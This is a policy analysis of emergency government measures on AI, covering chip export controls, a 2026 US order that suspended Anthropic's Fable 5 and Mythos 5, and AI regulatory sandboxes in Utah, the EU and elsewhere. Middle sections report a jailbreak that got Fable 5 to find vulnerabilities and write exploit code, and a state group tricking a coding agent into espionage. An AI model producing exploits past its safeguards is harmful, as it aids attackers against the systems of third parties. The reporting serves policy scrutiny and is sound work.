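Supporters of this approach can point out that the US got rare earths in return, which American factories needed and the government had few other ways to obtain quickly. But a government that is willing to trade away its controls also invites retaliation. China had learned by the autumn of 2025 that restricting rare earths could get American controls lifted, and its October measures worked within weeks. The truce may have affected other tools too. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had made no additions to the Entity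 List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Buyers can stockpile more when they get more warning. A letter that takes effect immediately gives them almost none, but they can often guess what is coming. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in roughly the ten weeks before the April notice. In May the president of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, told investors that the company already had a strong stockpile of chips.

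Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026) quotes the prosecutor's allegation that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has yet tested these claims.

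Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in data centres abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that remote computing wasn't an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It changed this position only with the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

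Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because of the risk of diversion, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

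The rule took effect three days after BIS made it public, but data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The loophole had been open for almost 18 years, and the models that Chinese developers trained on rented chips during that time will keep working.

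## Withdraw a model already in use, as the US did in June 2026

The Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia and Synopsys stopped future sales. On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic the same kind of private letter about two AI models already in use. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night and didn't restore the more widely used one until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

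### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its classifiers blocked requests that looked like attempts to get help with hacking.

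Officials knew the launch was coming. In the weeks before it, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another source said only that officials had not objected (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

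Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought contract terms that would keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting that label in court. The two sides had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

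Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after the launch, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

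The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings, Digital Today reports. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg later obtained. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

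In export law, a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which is called a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a Canadian on a work visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

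| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time, from the warning | Jassy's call, 11 June | Letter, 12 June | 1 day |
| Decision time, from the launch | 9 June | Letter, 12 June | 3 days |
| Legal lag | Letter, 12 June | Same moment | None |
| Compliance time | 5:21 p.m., 12 June | About 10 p.m. | Under 5 hours |
| Correction time, Mythos 5 for approved US users | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
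| Correction time, both models | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |

### What the Amazon report showed

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do things its safeguards should have prevented, but they disagree about how much that mattered. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities at once.

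These results came from the company with the most to gain from them, but the other models were on sale, so officials could have repeated the comparison. One outside expert also broadly agreed with the results. Before the order arrived, Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's programme for rewarding people who report bugs. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions normal defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason to give her view less weight, but nobody seems to have published a rebuttal.

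Officials described a much more serious problem. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI "czar", said the jailbreak gave access to something like a working cyber weapon. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

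That last point partly answers Anthropic's comparison. Running the same tasks on several models shows whether those particular answers were dangerous, but not how much further an attacker could have pushed the most capable model with the same trick. Fable 5's safeguards held back far more capability than Haiku 4.5's did, and Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. The jailbreak would have to be tested on harder tasks to know whether it was minor. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says it deliberately set the safeguards to block a wide margin of harmless work, so that a jailbreak could get into that margin without reaching anything harmful. If the NSA ran harder tests and found otherwise, it hasn't published them.

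Lutnick gave another justification, writing that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A further justification, which Semafor reported from unnamed sources, was that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence supported this suspicion, and that according to Anthropic the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

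The worry about China had some precedent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into carrying out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, add that the campaign used mostly simple, open-source tools and that only a few intrusions succeeded.

### The disputed afternoon of 12 June

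A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

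Anthropic's side says the warning was the first sign that the government saw a national security threat, and that officials gave no details of the threat. Axios also cites an official who says the talks began early on Friday, not at 1 p.m.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. Even by Anthropic's timing, more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter, which is consistent with officials' claim that they spent hours asking. Both sides agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Amodei thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify it. They disagree about whether the request was reasonable.

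It probably wasn't reasonable to expect a repair in 90 minutes. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique during the two weeks or so after the order, and nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so the only practical way to comply with "fix it or pull it" was to pull the model. Anthropic could have paused access voluntarily, though, which would have been better for it in some ways. It could have kept its foreign staff working on the fix while Fable 5 was down, and avoided giving the government a precedent. One source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "this would have never happened".

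Anthropic objected to the standard more than to the request. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It also called the order a misunderstanding, but that proved too optimistic.

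Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He said that an evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread had led to it, not a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work was handled elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, S&P Global reported. That answer is awkward because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought differently on 12 June, or Commerce may have relied on the NSA.

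### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

The first is the power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The department had one day, and there is no public sign that it went through the Act's slow process for identifying such a technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

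The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows an is-informed letter where goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied to every country and every foreigner, and Lutnick didn't explain how supplying a British hospital, for example, would help Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it.

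A narrower order might have changed nothing, because Anthropic already barred users in China and a Chinese officer can pretend to be a customer in Singapore. But that argument for a broad order would also justify banning almost any online service that a hostile state might want to use, and it would leave the regulation's list of countries with little purpose.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

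The larger legal question is whether Anthropic exported anything when someone abroad used Fable 5, since the model's weights never left the company's servers.

The letter conflicts with the department's own earlier position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software as uncontrolled as long as the customer received no source code or underlying technology. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Critics of the letter ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had.

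Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely replies. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreign person as an export. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, source code or design, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any of these. The department could answer that users can still extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this.

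However, the regulations already reach the opposite conclusion on a similar problem. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. A patient person can work back from object code to something like the source, but the rules still say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering the source doesn't create a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would.

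Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised a cleverer theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 told someone how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This would justify controls on certain answers. To justify a ban on every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate out the dangerous ones, which depends on the disputed evidence about the jailbreak.

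Weights would have been the easiest thing to restrict legally, since they plainly are the technology. But an order covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed for the repair.

Experts disagreed about how a court challenge would end. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as speech. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on remote access. It is less certain that a judge would have ruled on that question, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual grounds for challenging an agency.

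### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order. It was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage cases. Some of its developers worked from Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing control covered access to a model hosted in the cloud.

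The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in comments published by her law firm, Spencer Fane, that the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The correction within 18 days was good for Legion, but it also meant that no court ruled on that question, so the government can send the same letter again with its legal theory untested.

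### What the shutdown cost

The withdrawal interrupted work in progress for Anthropic customers who had connected Fable 5 to their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure didn't cover this, because the supplier could not legally fix it, and customers usually had no remedy in their contracts. Other customers had to find out whether they were using the model at all. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for tools that called it indirectly, such as coding environments or sales platforms that switch automatically to the newest model.

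The loss was smaller than "hundreds of millions of people" suggests, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which had met their needs the week before. There seems to be no estimate of the total cost to customers or to Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering.

Foreign staff at Anthropic lost access to their own company's best models for two weeks. Lutnick exempted them on 26 June.

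On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, objecting to the ban on behalf of defenders. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and more than 100 by Tuesday, including those of the head of the security company Sophos and security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that the same issue existed in other leading models and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use something else. The letter is good evidence about what defenders do with such tools but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris was the signatory to whom Anthropic had shown the paper, and most of the others were probably relying on accounts of it.

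The damage to trust may outlast the order's other harms. The order made no exception for allies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that someone else could unplug. A British member of Parliament, Al Carns, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models would gain most. He gave no figures, and it is too early to measure the effect. But governments have acted on similar worries before. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny others GPS helped persuade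 Europe to build its own system.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials nearly every day. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick's second letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter left Fable 5 barred. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, but it went to users whom the government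 had vetted.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 at first remained limited to approved US organizations. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and deal with security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
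- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, access to the safeguards, and staff to help with testing. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this only expanded existing work, since Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

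The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. This will continue to affect programmers even though the order has ended.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft method for scoring jailbreaks. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because Moussouris described fairly ordinary requests. The draft doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, so two honest reviewers could still disagree about an easy jailbreak with small effects. They would at least be arguing about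 the same things, which Bessent and Amodei apparently weren't.

### Why it took only a day

All four of the possible reasons for speed were present, although two of them worked in an unexpected way.

The department relied on existing law, but it was doubtful that the law gave it this power. The letter still worked on a Friday evening because the power was plausible enough that Anthropic wouldn't risk disobeying. The company faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and the power turned out to be valid, and a court challenge would have taken longer than the negotiations did.

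Compliance was simple only because Anthropic did more than the letter required. Blocking only foreigners would have required passport checks on a huge number of users, while switching the model off took an evening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials understood this and used export law to get a shutdown they had no direct power to order. Officials had just asked Anthropic that afternoon to take the models down for everyone, which supports this reading.

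The other two reasons were that the letter bound one company and that nobody had to consult the public or other departments. Anthropic's control of the servers also mattered, because a letter about an open-weight model would have arrived after people had downloaded it.

Preparation probably helped too. Bessent had been handling the response to Mythos since the spring, and the NSA had already asked for emergency controls. Jassy's call gave officials a reason to do what part of the government already wanted. Counting this preparation, the decision took weeks.

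### Whether it was a false alarm

On the public evidence, the order was probably excessive, at least as a response to the jailbreak. Weaker models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, and the only outside reviewer known to have assessed the paper thought the response excessive. The way the order ended also suggests this. Officials had reportedly asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, but settled for a filter against one technique. That filter would not have made the model safe if the jailbreak had revealed a serious general weakness.

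Lewis also called the ban a response to an overstated risk, partly because AI, unlike missiles, had no real-world examples of harm. The 2025 espionage campaign is such an example, though a modest one. A highly capable hacking model with imperfect safeguards was a real danger in June 2026, but the order did little about it beyond delaying it by 18 days.

The shutdown may have been useful for a reason that had little to do with Amazon's report. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. No one has said whether agencies used the time to fix serious flaws.

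Some people suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating that he had thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received a request and released its model within 13 days, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties.

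Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so its legal citations are known. The government has not said what the NSA found, whether it ran the same tests on other companies' models, or whether anyone linked to China had actually used the jailbreak. Proof of such use would change the verdict, because it would justify a much faster and blunter response than a laboratory finding would.

The four House members asked Lutnick most of these questions in their letter of 18 June and requested answers by 26 June. Commerce has apparently not published any.

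## Allow limited use in a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and often with some rules relaxed. A sandbox is less restrictive than a suspension or an export letter, which usually takes a service away from everyone it covers. (The isolated computers in which developers test their models are also called sandboxes, but are unrelated.) The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, opened an influential early regulatory sandbox in 2016, and several governments have since adapted the idea for AI.

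No sandbox appears to have responded to an AI incident within weeks. Governments built sandboxes to admit products that old rules keep out, and most have been slow even at that. But a scheme that already has staff and a standard contract might be able to admit a new model quickly.

### From application to exit report

Utah runs the best-documented AI sandbox. A company applies to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy when a state rule blocks its product. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps, which fall into four stages:

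- Application: the company sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more on the product's risks. Officials review it and pass it to outside clinicians and technical experts.
- Conditions: officials try to make the product fail, then negotiate a contract. It must specify who may use the product, which rule the state is relaxing, the safeguards, and what the company must tell users and the state. The agency that regulates the field has to sign too.
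- Supervised testing: the company sends data every month, and officials audit it. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.
- Exit: in the eleventh month the company reports on safety and benefits, and may ask for an extension or a change in the law.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows a first term of up to 12 months, which the office can extend twice.

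Under the EU AI Act, the authority writes a report when a firm leaves the sandbox, and the firm can later use it as evidence that its product complies with the Act. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. A 2026 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argued that few companies will volunteer for such close scrutiny in return for little more than guidance.

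### Slow to create

The AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. A year before that date, only Spain had one running and sixteen states had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

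Spain announced its sandbox pilot in June 2022, before the EU AI Act became law, and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in April 2025. The participating firms mainly practised complying with duties that didn't yet apply to them.

Texas's scheme has more generous terms, but no private company seems to have entered it. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) lets approved companies test AI without a state licence or registration, for up to 36 months according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state has to consult a new AI council on the scheme's design. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*, written after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, reported that appointments to the council were still pending. The six agencies were using a separate sandbox for the public sector.

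The FCA and Singapore were quicker, partly because their schemes waive no rules and so needed no new law. In April 2025 the FCA proposed AI Live Testing, in which its staff advise firms that are testing AI on customers. By December its first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organizations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot began in February 2025, its report came out in May, and it became a permanent sandbox in July.

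| Scheme | Clock starts | First participants | Set-up time | Relaxes rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Announcement, June 2022 | April 2025 | 34 months | No |
| Utah | Law signed, March 2024 | 2 December 2024 | About 9 months | Yes, state rules |
| Other EU states | Act in force, August 2024 | Due by August 2027 | Up to 3 years | Protection from fines |
| Singapore | Pilot launched, February 2025 | By May 2025 | 3 months at most | No |
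| UK FCA | Proposal, April 2025 | By December 2025 | About 8 months | No |
| Texas | Law in force, January 2026 | None known | Over 6 months so far | Yes, state rules |

### How long one company waits

Once a sandbox exists, the wait for a decision should be much shorter, but hardly any sandboxes publish their decision times. Utah gives the date it signed each agreement but apparently not the date of each application. It signed its first agreement, with the mental-health chatbot ElizaChat, 215 days after the office's legal powers began, so the decision took at most that long if ElizaChat applied after that date. Clinical applicants usually go through several rounds of revisions.

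A service can launch soon after the agreement is signed. Utah signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions (OPEN MINDS, *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). The service went live in December (Deseret News, 2026).

The EU has set a three-month benchmark for answering an application, but as of July 2026 the European Commission hadn't adopted the detailed rules that are supposed to put it into effect. The FCA admits firms in groups, so an applicant also has to wait for the next round to open.

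### What Utah learned from prescription renewals

Doctronic's software can renew about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. It can't handle controlled substances or change a dose. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the software issues them, and in the third they check a random sample.

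Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages for the first five months, converted here to counts per 1,000 requests. The software recommended renewal in 720 cases and passed 280 to a doctor. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of the 720 renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65, leaving about 22 that neither doctor thought appropriate based on the information the software had gathered.

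These figures probably make the software look better than it is. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only reduce the number of doubtful renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. Doctors also thought the software had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases it passed on.

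Renewal is doubtful, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported about three months after launch that nobody had told the state of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. The office also admitted that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

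The state has tightened the test since then. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total before it could move to the second phase. If *n* trials produce no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or 1.2% for 250 trials. If most of those 250 renewals were for blood-pressure pills, officials would also learn little about antidepressant renewals. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals. Officials also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

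### Doctors who heard about it afterwards

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live. In the letter, 11 of the board's 14 members strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. The state refused the next day, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

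That answer is good for the first phase but weaker for the third, when the software would renew most prescriptions without a doctor looking at them, which was the board's worry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, which it could have done before launch by delaying the programme a few weeks.

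TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes a commentary by Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar. She also objected that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries and that the company might later change the tool without the scrutiny it faced at the start. The office now says that patients keep their right to sue and that companies must insure themselves against AI errors or cover the cost directly.

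Utah expanded its programme in September 2026 by letting another company, Nolla Health, issue first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and that the software then prescribes by itself for 500 more, with a doctor reviewing its decisions daily. Utah's general guidance requires 95% agreement before such a pilot can loosen its supervision, and Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations.

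In the same article, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can't waive federal law. If Nolla's software counts as a medical device, it may need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration regardless of any agreement with Utah. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules.

### Favoured firms

A company in a sandbox can do something its competitors can't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) is mostly complimentary, but warns that waivers for single companies risk preferential treatment and involve too much paperwork to scale up. The foundation would prefer waivers for any company that meets a published performance standard.

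Admission to a sandbox also seems to help firms raise money. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the FCA's original sandbox than comparable firms that hadn't entered. This may be partly because investors treat admission as a mark of quality, an impression Utah tries to avoid by stating that it does not endorse participants.

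There is much less evidence of gains for customers. The Utah Office of Regulatory Relief credits Homie Title, a participant in the state's separate sandbox for all industries, with saving customers over $13 million, but that is the office's own figure. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga assert in *Agile AI governance* that firms with systematic monitoring have fewer delays in launching AI, but they give no numbers.

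### What changed in the rules

In 2025, Utah passed a law that limits what mental-health chatbots can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Deseret News credits the law to the work of the state's AI office. The office's research probably mattered more than its sandbox, because ElizaChat had joined the sandbox only weeks before the legislature met. The Doctronic pilot, whose first term was due to end in October 2026, has apparently not led to any change in Utah's prescribing law. In December 2025, Spain's pilot produced guides that help companies comply with the AI Act but don't change any rule.

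This is a modest record, though it's early to call it a failure. A sandbox can also be useful if it shows that a rule should stay as it is, which wouldn't count as a change.

### Could a sandbox take in a new frontier model?

Some of Utah's conditions would suit a new frontier model well. When nobody knows what a model can do, it is sensible to cap the number of users and widen access only after agreed results. Utah can also respond quickly to a severe failure, since companies must report it within 24 hours and doctors then go back to checking every prescription.

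These conditions depend on a narrow task. Nolla's software can only choose from approved acne treatments, and a doctor can recognize a bad choice. Regulators can't list the permitted answers of a model that writes code, gives legal advice and discusses biology. Small trials are also poor at finding rare misuse. A trial of 500 users without a problem would only rule out problems that affect more than about one user in 170, while the danger might come from one user in a million. Officials would have to rely on choosing the users carefully, as they did when Mythos 5 returned to approved organizations.

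Developers also have little reason to apply. In most places they don't need permission to release a model, so a sandbox has no rule to waive. Anthropic had a reason to accept conditions in June because the alternative was a ban.

A standing sandbox could probably admit a frontier model in two or three weeks if it already had a written contract, a list of vetted users, and testers on call. Officials arranged the limited return of Mythos 5 in 14 days without any of these. But no existing scheme is prepared for this. Utah's office had five full-time staff in January 2026, according to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform.

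The most promising candidate is a new EU-level sandbox that the Omnibus gave to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Office's role also covers products that a developer builds on its own model, so one authority could deal with both the model and the product. But if the AI Office took three months to answer an application, as envisaged for national sandboxes, the developer might well have a newer model by then.

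## Limit and correct mistakes

Officials will sometimes act too late if they wait for proof of a danger, and sometimes act needlessly if they respond to a warning. No procedure removes both risks, but officials can estimate which error would do more harm and design their orders so that mistaken ones end quickly.

### When to act before the facts are in

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Let *L* be the harm per day that a measure would prevent if the danger is real, and *C* the daily cost of the measure, which people pay either way. Acting now pays when

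*p* × *L* > *C*

In an example with invented numbers, a company warns officials that a new chatbot can help people break into hospital networks, and officials think the warning has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, suspending the chatbot would prevent $50 million of harm a day. The suspension would cost the chatbot's users and developer $6 million a day. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million a day, so the suspension is worthwhile, even though four out of five such warnings would be false alarms. Officials should act whenever *p*, the chance that the warning is right, is above 6/50, or 12%.

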